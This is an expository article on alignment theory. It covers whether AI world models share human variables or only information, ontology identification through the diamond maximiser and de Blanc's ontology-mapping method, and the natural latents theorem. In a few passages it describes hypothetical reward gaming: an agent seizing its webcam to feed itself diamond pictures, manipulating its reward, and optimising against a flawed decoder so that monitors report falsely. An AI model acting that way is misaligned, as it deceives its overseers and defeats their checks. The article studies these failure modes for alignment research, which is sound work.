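# Which alignment proposals need an AI to share our variables, and which need only shared information

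## What it means to share information and what it means to share variables

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Many methods work from outside a system, by rewarding or correcting its behaviour. Other proposals work inside the system, where people read what it has inferred about the world, alter it, or build a goal from it. These proposals all rely on some relation between the quantities inside the system and human concepts, but the relation they need differs. Some only need people to be able to extract a fact from the system's internal state. Others need a part of that state to correspond to the human concept, so that people can inspect that part, set it, or write a goal in terms of it.

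### World models and their variables

A world model is the internal model a system uses to predict its observations. For example, a system that guards a diamond in a vault might observe the vault through camera images. To predict the next image well, its world model will probably have to track things the images don't show directly, such as whether the diamond is still there while a guard stands in front of the lens. A quantity that the model infers rather than observes directly is called a latent variable. The set of variables a world model uses to describe the world is its ontology.

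Two models can make the same predictions with different ontologies. Suppose one navigator records a ship's position as latitude and longitude, and another records it as distance and bearing from a lighthouse. Each can calculate the other's numbers, but changing the longitude while keeping the latitude fixed alters one number in the first log and usually both in the second. The navigators can easily convert between the two. Conversion is much harder when one set of variables is a neural network's activations, because they are unlabeled and nobody knows the formula.

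One reason to hope that the conversion will be easy is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for in a series of posts. According to this hypothesis, many kinds of mind in the same environment come to use approximately the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), a detailed review and critique of Wentworth's work, explains the intuition with a mouse that flees from a cat. The motion of each of the cat's hairs is soon lost in noise and never affects the mouse in a way the mouse could predict. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, so they are worth tracking, and the same would be true for creatures with quite different aims. If AI systems converge on our concepts in this way, much of the work of finding those concepts inside them is already done.

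"The same concepts" can mean several things, however, and the proposals in alignment need different ones.

### Four levels

Let C be a human concept that has a value in each situation, say 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not. Let Z be the AI's internal state.

*The information is present* when the conditional entropy H(C | Z) is near zero. Conditional entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer would still be about C if they knew Z exactly, knew the statistics that link the two, and had unlimited time to calculate. At zero, Z determines C. The condition is "near zero" rather than zero because some concepts are latent variables that even the full physical state does not determine exactly. Wentworth's example is the temperature of a gas, which we can estimate very precisely from the average particle energy in one chunk of the gas. "Shared information" means only that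 this condition holds.

*The concept is recoverable* when people can find a decoder for C with the data and computation they have. A decoder that merely exists in principle is not enough.

A concept C is a *shared variable* when part of the AI's state tracks C, people can set that part while holding the rest fixed, and the AI's later computation uses that part as C. The last condition rules out copies of C that the network doesn't use. For example, a network might hold two copies of C and act on only one. If a probe (a small decoder trained on the network's activations to predict a labelled concept) reads the other copy, overwriting that copy would not change what the network does.

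*The coordinates are shared* when both systems also encode C in the same way. A decoder fitted to one system would then work unchanged on the other, so nobody would have to learn a translator, which is a map from the AI's internal state to the values of human concepts.

### Information that nobody can get at

The presence of information is a very weak condition for a language model to meet. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that the map from prompts to hidden states, the vectors a model computes on the way to an output, is injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains what this implies for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each matrix of last-layer hidden states comes from exactly one input text, so recovering the text has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing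 it efficiently.

These states therefore also determine everything the text determines, including its language, its number of commas, and whether some long number in it is prime. But the text alone determines all this too, so the presence of this information in the network is no evidence that the network has computed any of it.

Jenner and colleagues give the extreme case of a one-way permutation. This is a function f that never sends two inputs to the same output and that anyone can calculate quickly, but that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Since f(X) determines X completely, the two have as much mutual information as possible. (Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.) In practice, though, having f(X) brings nobody closer to X. An AI that stored our concept in such a form would share all the relevant information with us, but we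 couldn't use it.

They object that the theorems about natural abstractions are all statements of information theory, which doesn't describe how a system encodes what it stores. When people say that two minds have learned the same abstractions, they mean that translating between the two would be fairly easy, and it doesn't seem possible even to state that claim using information theory alone. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed, and that his main work over the preceding month had been on how abstractions are encoded.

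A version of information theory that does take computation into account already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an observer who may use only predictors from some family V, for example all linear ones. Let H_V(C | Z) be the lowest expected prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value) that any predictor in V achieves when it receives Z, and let H_V(C) be the lowest loss without Z. The usable information from Z to C is the difference:

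I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase it, whereas in ordinary information theory no processing of a message can increase the information it carries about anything else. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a language-processing program must predict a label from an encrypted text. Decrypting the text raises the usable information from about zero, though it adds no information in Shannon's sense. Usable information can also differ by direction. If V holds all polynomial-time predictors and h is a one-way function, X carries a lot of usable information about h(X), but h(X) carries very little about X. So a map from human concepts into an AI's state may be easy to compute even when the reverse map is infeasible.

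High usable information means that a good decoder exists within V. For the concept to be recoverable in the sense defined above, people must also be able to find such a decoder from a limited number of labelled examples. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from samples. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and grows with the complexity of V. A richer V can decode concepts from more tangled encodings, but it needs more labels before anybody can trust the result. The bound also assumes that the labelled samples come from the same distribution as the cases of interest, an assumption that several alignment proposals cannot make.

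### Two bits, stored in two ways

A concept can be easy to recover without being a shared variable. The smallest example uses two independent fair coin flips, C and N. C is the concept, and N is a nuisance that nobody cares about for its own sake but that people may want left alone. System A stores (C, N). System B stores (M, N), where M is C xor N, so it is 1 when C and N differ and 0 when they agree.

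| C | N | A's state (C, N) | B's state (M, N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both systems hold two bits, and both determine C. In B the rule is C = M xor N. The two slots of B determine C together, but neither carries any information about C by itself. N is independent of C by construction. M equals N when C is 0 and is the opposite of N when C is 1. Since N is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either case, so is M.

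A linear probe on B fails for this reason. It computes a score w₁M + w₂N + b and predicts C = 1 when the score is positive. The scores of the states (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). To be right in all four cases, the probe would need negative scores for the first pair and positive scores for the second, which is impossible when the sums are equal. The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right. A linear regression does worse. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear regression, usable information is the share of the variance explained, R², multiplied by the variance. For C, R² is 1 in system A and 0 in system B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can carry much total information but little that a linear predictor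 can use.

C is still easy to recover from B. A decoder that is allowed a single product term can compute it without error as C = M + N − 2MN. Problems arise when we try to write a value of C rather than read it.

Suppose an editor wants to set C to 1 without changing N. In A, the editor writes a 1 in the first slot, whatever the current state. In B, the target state is (1 xor N, N), so the editor has to read N first, then write 1 into M if N is 0 and 0 if N is 1. Flipping M always flips C, but this helps only if the editor knows the current value of C. An editor who mistakes M for C and writes a 1 there will set C to 1 in only half the cases.

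B's encoding is no more scrambled than A's. A has no variable for M and has to compute it as C xor N. If B's task depends on whether the two coins differ, M is the natural variable to store. The example seems to favor A only because people happen to care about C.

### What a translator can and cannot do

B has no part that corresponds to C, but people who know the whole conversion can still make the edit. Call the conversion T: it takes (M, N) to (M xor N, N), and so turns B's state into A's. The inverse takes (C, N) back to (C xor N, N). To set C in B, apply T, write a 1 in the first slot, and apply the inverse:

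(M, N) → (M xor N, N) → (1, N) → (1 xor N, N)

This is the same state-dependent write as before. So if we know a two-way translator for the whole state, we can write without matching individual parts.

A decoder for C alone cannot distinguish an edit that changes C and preserves N from one that changes both. Suppose B is in the state (M, N) = (0, 0), so that C = 0, and the decoder computes M xor N. The editor can change M, which gives (1, 0), or N, which gives (0, 1). Either edit changes the decoder's output to 1, but only the change to M preserves the nuisance N. The decoder scores both edits equally because nothing in it represents what should stay the same.

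Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a circuit with nearly the same structure. Two of its internal variables, B₁ and B₂, feed an output gate that is 1 when they agree. A second version of the circuit keeps B₁ but replaces B₂ with a variable D that records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. Each version can be translated exactly into the other. Holding B₂ at 1 is a "hard intervention" in the original circuit, meaning that it replaces the rule for one variable with a constant. In the second version, the same operation makes D copy B₁, so it is not a hard intervention there. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a general theory of edits that can rewrite the rules by which variables get their values. If a set of these edits is suitably modular, they behave like hard interventions on a translated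 set of variables.

The theory also supplies a test of whether a candidate part works as a variable. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces the candidate part's value in one run with its value from the other, and checks whether the output changes as the concept's role predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the hypothesised simple model give the same output. Suppose both two-bit systems then output C. Swapping A's first slot between runs always transfers C, so A scores 100 per cent. Swapping M transfers C only when N has the same value in both runs, so B scores 50 per cent, which is chance level. If the researcher applies T before the swap and its inverse after it (a *distributed*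 interchange intervention), B also scores 100 per cent.

That last result is somewhat worrying, because a translator good enough to turn B into A may be able to turn anything into anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted translator can perfectly align any algorithm with any neural network. Its experiments reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on networks with random, untrained weights. The learned translators also held up on unseen test data, so a held-out test set does not expose the problem, even though the proof looks like a case of overfitting. The paper recommends linear translators where there is reason to believe that a network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise a compromise between the translator's accuracy and its complexity.

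The term "shared variable" is therefore meaningful only if we restrict which translators are allowed. A part of the state can be a slot, or a direction in activation space that a simple map picks out, but not just anything an arbitrarily powerful function can construct.

### Whether the world picks the variables

If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds in a strong enough form, we would not have to make this choice, because the environment would determine which variables minds use. Wentworth's formal account identifies natural abstractions with functions of redundant information, which is information that can be obtained from many separate parts of a system. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with Wentworth's example of a rotating gear. One can estimate how fast the gear turns from any small patch of the metal by averaging the velocities of its atoms and accounting for the patch's distance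 from the axis. The gear's temperature is redundant in the same way.

Any weighted sum of speed and temperature is also redundant, and because the weights can vary smoothly, there is a continuous family of equally redundant concepts. According to the hypothesis, most minds settle on a roughly discrete set that includes speed and temperature but leaves out arbitrary mixtures. In 2023 Jenner and colleagues found no theorem that supported this. The mathematics defined all the redundant information at once and did not divide it into separate concepts.

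Mixtures of this sort are milder than the xor in the two-bit example. If a system stores speed plus temperature in one slot and speed minus temperature in another (in suitable units), a linear probe can recover the temperature. A fixed edit can also raise the temperature alone, by adding to the first slot and subtracting the same amount from the second. But someone who changes either slot as if it were the temperature will also change the speed.

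The critique's other example is a pair of particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. We can infer the sign of each position from the other, so the system contains redundant information. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which amounts to rotating the axes, the redundancy disappears, though nothing physical has changed and physicists use both descriptions all the time. A criterion meant to find the right variables therefore needs variables to start from. The same is true of natural latents, a form of the theory discussed under ontology identification, since their definition takes the division of the world into parts as given.

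Wentworth disagreed. He thought that the local structure of physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that variables mixing the states of several distant patches of space make no sense. One critic replied that a centre of mass mixes the states of many particles and is a perfectly reasonable variable. Wentworth also granted that locality leaves open how a mind represents each patch, but held that this freedom does not matter for natural abstraction. He is right as far as information is concerned. But C and N could both be facts about a single patch, and then systems A and B would differ only in how they represent that patch.

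*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a more sweeping objection, attributing any convergence almost entirely to similarities between the minds rather than to the world. The post imagines two short programs that play a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels, all of which both programs can see. One earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the other for a white rim and a black inner square. The post predicts that the first program will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second will form "rim" and "inner square". This is a thought experiment, and nobody reports having run it, but if the prediction is right, the two programs share all their information but none of the variables that matter to their play.

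A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it applies to systems with fairly general capabilities, and that narrower systems use subsets of a common, discrete set of concepts. He added that other concepts are possible but less efficient to use. On that reading, the pixel game is not a counterexample. He said that a counterexample would be capable, general systems with different goals failing to converge.

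### What to ask of a proposal

The first thing to establish about any proposal is whether it reads, writes or optimises. Reading means decoding a concept C from the state, so a decoder for C is enough. Writing means changing the state to change C, which requires either a shared variable or a two-way translator that also specifies what stays fixed. Optimising means choosing actions by the decoded value of C. It needs a much more robust decoder than reading does, because the search favours any action that makes the decoder's output high, including actions for which that output is wrong.

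It also matters who finds the translator, which labels they use, and what happens outside the cases those labels cover. In the two-bit example, suppose people can label C only when N is 0. M and C are then equal, so the decoder "read M" and the correct decoder "M xor N" both fit every label, and more labels of the same kind will never separate them. When N is 1, "read M" is always wrong, so anyone who uses it as a monitor gets false reports in all those cases. An agent that uses it to choose actions will count the outcome C = 0, N = 1 as a success, and will pick that outcome if it is easier to bring about than C = 1.

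## Ontology identification: carrying a goal from one world model into another

An agent can end up with the wrong goal even when its designers wrote the goal correctly. They write it in terms of the variables in the agent's current world model, but the agent may later learn more and replace that model with one that lacks those variables. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, because the agent has to work out what its goal means in the new model before it can plan. Alignment researchers use the term "ontology identification problem" for the general task of finding what a goal refers to in a world model whose variables differ from those of the people who wrote the goal.

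### A goal written over carbon atoms

The standard example is the diamond maximiser. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for a program that would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond if run on a large enough computer. (The diamond in the vault illustrates a different problem, getting an AI to report what it knows.) Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a precise definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Nobody knew how to write the program, even with unlimited computing power, so he concludes that the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

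Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, distinguishes two things the programmers may not know. They may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or they may know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it in the agent's model.

Suppose the programmers know chemistry but no nuclear physics. In the agent's model, an atom is a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The programmers can then write the goal as one line of code that counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of type 6. Later, experiments show that atoms have parts. The best new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, or quantum fields, but no type-6 objects, so the line of code returns zero or crashes.

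A chemist in this position would decide that a carbon atom "really is" a nucleus of six protons with its electrons, and carry on. Arbital's article calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known candidate formula for it. The change of model loses none of the relevant information, because a state of the new model determines how much diamond there is at least as well as a state of the old model did. But the goal referred to a particular part of the old model that the new model doesn't have.

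### Repairs that do not work

The Arbital article tries out fixes on variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. A hypothesis here can be any program that predicts the bits coming from, say, a webcam. No general rule can count the diamonds in such programs, so we can't leave the hypotheses as they are and look for diamonds inside the best one. We know only what the program's outputs mean, because they have to match the webcam's. The rest of it might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world in some unknown format. In the article's most extreme case, the program simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and then predicts the webcam's next bits for reasons of its own.

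The programmers could avoid looking inside the agent by rewarding it for pictures of diamonds. The agent would then get the most reward by taking control of its webcam and feeding it such pictures. De Blanc similarly rejects reward signals because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may manipulate it.

Another fix is to allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms, so that the counting function always runs. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. Our universe isn't made of classical atoms, so none of the agent's hypotheses represents it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, and nobody can say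 what it would do in ours. Giving zero probability to every universe made of quarks has the same effect on behaviour as giving all such universes the same utility, so AIXI-atomic behaves as if it values only diamond whose carbon atoms have no parts. Programmers today could specify quantum fields instead of atoms, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may lie beneath them.

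A more realistic agent would keep a map of the world at several levels, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. A goal defined at the chemical level might survive a major change in the agent's physics. The Arbital article reports that nobody had a formal account of probability over such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. It also says that an agent will probably find a more efficient way to *represent* diamonds long before it discovers what underlies quarks, so ordinary learning could break the goal without any new physics.

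The article's most hopeful idea is to restrict the language in which the agent states its hypotheses. For example, every hypothesis might have to be a dynamic Bayesian network, a causal model that tracks variables from one time step to the next. Such networks can represent a huge range of environments, and one can use them to look for the cause of a picture of a diamond, which makes no sense with an arbitrary program. With luck, the best network would have a category for diamond. But it might instead simulate another program that models the environment, and then the network's variables would be little more than that program's memory cells.

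Even if the model's language is transparent, the programmers still have to find diamond in it. They could search for a description, such as things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. They can rerun the search whenever the model changes, but they have to guess in advance how the model will represent carbon. They could instead show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as what caused them, but pictures have many causes. Arbital adds a worry it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An agent able to model distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is simulating it, and those superintelligences could then make almost anything the most probable cause of its data. The agent could also ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them. If its goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, a model change that stops it from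 identifying diamonds will also stop it from identifying programmers.

People also have to make some of these decisions themselves. Carbon-14 has the same chemistry as ordinary carbon but two more neutrons. A goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition, written afterwards, includes it. Arbital compares this to asking how far our concern for persons should extend to chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the parts of a human mind.

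Christiano, in the comments, thought the whole difficulty came from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the goal into a model by hand, which everyone agrees would be hopeless for real values. Serious proposals specify goals indirectly, for example by learning what words refer to, and the process that taught the agent what a programmer is can keep working when the agent's model of physics changes. He granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

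He seems right about hand-written goals, but a learned goal needs a translator too, and it is learned from labels for situations people have already met. Whether the goal picks out the right thing in a new ontology depends on how it generalises, as it did for the decoder trained only on cases with N = 0.

### De Blanc's map

De Blanc proposed a method for a simple class of models four years before Yudkowsky posed the diamond problem. Each model has a finite set of hidden states. When the agent takes action x, the state changes according to the probabilities in a matrix Tˣ, and each state produces an observation according to the probabilities in a matrix A. The old model has n₀ states and the new one has n₁. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, which makes it possible to compare the models.

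The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it sends each new state s to a probability distribution over old states r, so it is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U over the old states it might correspond to:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U(r)

The remaining problem is to choose φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' names. If the models are structurally identical, φ should be an exact one-to-one match, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly be one. He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires two things of the pair.

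One demand concerns what actions do. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold with the roles of the models reversed. The other demand is that a state and its translation should predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which tells how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another, and minimises the total:

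Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, where the matrix sizes don't fit. The version here follows his text.)

His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, that it can step left or right, and that it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple hill-climbing search, started ten times from random values, got stuck in several different local optima. The best result was this φ:

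| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated goal gives value 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other cell, which is what most people would want. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the recovery of the middle cell, which returns to itself with probability 0.276.

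The right end is an easy goal to carry over, because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had instead been to stand in old cell 3, the same table would give the new cells the values 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to new cell 4. Old cell 3 was both next to the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits new cell 4 and the second fits the middle cell. Minimising the mismatch picks one of them without considering why anybody wanted the agent in old cell 3.

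### The two-bit case again

De Blanc's method does not require any part of the new model to match the old variable, as the two-bit system from the previous section shows. The old model has one variable, C, and the goal is C = 1. Waiting changes nothing, pressing a switch reverses C, and a lamp shows the value of C. The new model stores M and N, where C = M xor N. Pressing the switch reverses M, and N never changes.

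| New state (M, N) | Lamp | Old state under φ | Translated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | off | C = 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | on | C = 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | C = 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | off | C = 0 | 0 |

With this φ, the agent can assign a value to every state and use those values to plan. In (0, 0) it presses the switch, and in (1, 0) it waits. Neither slot of its state equals C, but a translator from whole states to values of C is enough, because the agent changes C by acting on the world and nobody has to overwrite C inside its state.

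If the lamp is removed, pressing the switch still reverses M just as it reverses C, so maps that read the old variable as M, 1 − M or 1 − C fit as well as the one that reads it as C. All four get the same score, because swapping the states (0, 1) and (1, 1) leaves the behaviour of the new model unchanged, and so does swapping 0 and 1 throughout M. De Blanc requires that the names of states make no difference, so his criterion cannot choose between the maps. The four translated goals are C = 1, C = 0, M = 1 and M = 0, and one of them is the opposite of what the designers wanted. The agent needs further evidence that breaks the symmetry, such as an observation that depends on C or a label from someone who knows it; more computing power would not help.

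The method is also hard to apply to trained networks because it works on explicit lists of states, and a model with 300 binary variables has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies, and he presented it as a starting point.

### When a translation must exist

De Blanc looks for the best map between two given models. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a theorem about which variables are safe to use when the other model is unknown. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a model of the same environment, and the models may be very different inside. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable,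 Λ_A, is a function of Bob's latent, Λ_B, whatever Bob's model looks like.

The theorem concerns two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Both agents must accept this division, and they must agree on the joint distribution:

P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model]

Each agent's latent must also satisfy *mediation*, which means that it explains everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once we know the latent, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

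P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, since the rolls are independent once we know the bias. The other condition, *redundancy*, requires that each part alone determine the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant over small patches of its frame, because we can tell the colour from any patch. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's usual example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which we have already seen is redundant. It also mediates, because the detailed states of two chunks of gas some distance apart are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

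The theorem is that Alice gets her guarantee if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

We first prove the "if" part in the exact case. Given any value of Bob's latent, Λ_B, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ_A, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows only one value of Λ_A, so Λ_A is a function of Λ_B.

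This argument assumes only that Alice's latent is redundant and that Bob's is a mediator. If both latents are natural, the argument also applies with their roles swapped, so each latent determines the other. Any mediator must therefore contain at least the information in a natural latent, and a redundant variable can contain no more than that.

For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates (once we know X₁, there is nothing left to learn about it). Alice's guarantee then requires Λ_A to be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Λ_A must be a function of X₂ as well. Λ_A therefore satisfies redundancy, and the set-up already assumed mediation.

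An exact natural latent rarely exists. It requires that some function of X₁ always equal some function of X₂, and that the two parts be independent once we know this common value. The approximate version therefore matters more. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share, in bits, when we know Λ_B. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the entropies that remain in Λ_A when we know only X₁ or only X₂. Then:

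H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

To see why, suppose we know Λ_B but are still uncertain about Λ_A. Learning X₁ would leave at most ε₁ of that uncertainty. The amount it removes is the information X₁ shares with Λ_A. Since X₂ gives us Λ_A up to an error of ε₂, and X₁ shares at most ε_med with X₂, X₁ can remove at most ε_med + ε₂. Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red covers both redundancy errors. Their bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so they advise grouping the observables, for instance treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500.

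### Two batches of 1,000 flips

Their worked example shows how large the errors are in a simple case. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The bias mediates between them exactly, so ε_med is 0.

The median of the first batch is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch almost always has the same median. Summing over all possible pairs of counts, Wentworth and Lorell find that someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. A rough check gives about the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. Those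 are about 6 per cent of the coins Carol considers possible, and each adds up to one bit of uncertainty, weighted by its probability.

By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately reduces this to 0.058, because one of them is zero. Computing the uncertainty directly, with a normal approximation to the number of heads, gives about 0.04 bits. The 0.12-bit bound is therefore about three times too large, which is reasonable given how weak the theorem's assumptions are.

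Neither quantity in the example is an exact natural latent. The median doesn't mediate, because even when we know that both batches came up mostly heads, they are still correlated through the bias. The bias isn't fully redundant, because the first batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about it and the second adds roughly half a bit. That half bit doesn't shrink when both batches get longer, since doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor. The paper's redundancy condition is stricter, because it covers uncertainty about the entire latent. An exact real number never meets it, so the bias has to be rounded first, which makes it mediate less well. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias of a die an approximate natural latent, where "approximate" allows for errors of this size.

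### What the theorem delivers

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, so the information is present, which is the weakest of the four levels in the previous section. It gives Alice no procedure for finding the function from Bob's latent to hers. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone could compute that function if they found it, because Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁, which mediates just as well as X₁ does. The "only if" proof depends on Bobs of this kind. A Bob whose latent is a raw patch of the photograph meets every condition of the theorem but has nothing we would call a concept of the bicycle's colour.

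The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Alice's latent is a separate part of Bob's state. If C is a natural latent and N is a coin flip of Bob's own, Bob can store C xor N in one slot and N in another, as system B did. Together the two slots mediate between X₁ and X₂, but neither alone carries any information about C. Requiring Bob's latent to be natural as well would exclude N. But X₁ and X₂ often share several facts, and the natural latent is then the whole set of shared facts. Any one-to-one recoding of that set is equally natural, so the rotation objection applies again.

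Wentworth accepts much of this. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he writes that natural latents reveal a lot about what information minds need to pass around and "a lot less about how to represent it", and he lists the choice of representation among the next problems to solve. He does think the conditions can sometimes divide a bundle. For example, a summary of an electronic circuit splits into wires and transistors if we look for components that are natural over different physical pieces of the circuit. The 2025 paper also suggests that a system with limited internal bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents at its bottlenecks. That would bring us closer to shared variables, but it is an intuition about optimised systems, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

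The natural latent also depends heavily on the agreed division into X₁ and X₂. A comment on *Natural Latents: The Math* describes an office that receives three boxes of donuts. All three have the same ratio of big to small donuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Suppose we don't know the ratios and sample each box many times. If we compare box 1 with box 2, the natural latent is approximately both ratios together. If we treat boxes 1 and 2 as one part and box 3 as the other, it is the size ratio alone. If we treat the three boxes as separate parts, there is no natural latent, because the flavour ratio is needed to explain what boxes 1 and 2 have in common but can't be estimated from box 3. Two agents who grouped the boxes differently would therefore arrive at different concepts.

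Nearly agreeing on the distribution is not enough either, as Wentworth argues in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 10,000 random bits. Alice is certain that they are unrelated, while Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the second is a copy of the first. For any pair of strings, Bob's probability is at least 99.9 per cent of Alice's, so if she is right, it would take a great many samples to tell their predictions apart. Alice needs no latent. But in Bob's model the strings share about 10 bits on average, a thousandth of 10,000, and he has a natural latent that nothing in Alice's model determines. It carries the shared bits by recording either "not copied" or "copied, and here is the string".

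In an ontological crisis, the old and new models must disagree somewhere, or the agent would have no reason to switch. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this, because X₁ and X₂ need not include everything the agents observe. We can choose observations that both theories predict equally well, such as chemistry at room temperature. But then the theorem determines the translation only for states that have some probability under the agreed distribution. A diamond maximiser with the resources of a galaxy would soon be working with matter in conditions no chemist has sampled, where the theorem does not determine the translation.

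The errors are also averages, so a bound of 0.12 bits permits total ignorance of a yes-or-no fact in 12 per cent of cases. Carol's error comes almost entirely from the nearly fair coins. Someone who only reads the latent can often tolerate that, but an agent that optimises the latent may seek out the cases where the error is large.

### Which human concepts qualify

The fact that a stone is diamond is plausibly part of a natural latent. Any patch of the stone shows carbon atoms in a diamond lattice, and once we know the material, the temperature, the orientation of the crystal and a few other shared facts, the jostling of atoms in one patch is nearly independent of the jostling in another. The *amount* of diamond in the universe isn't redundant, because no single patch reveals it. A diamond maximiser would therefore need a goal that adds up many local latents. The next proposal, value pointing,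 deals with goals built from latents in this way.

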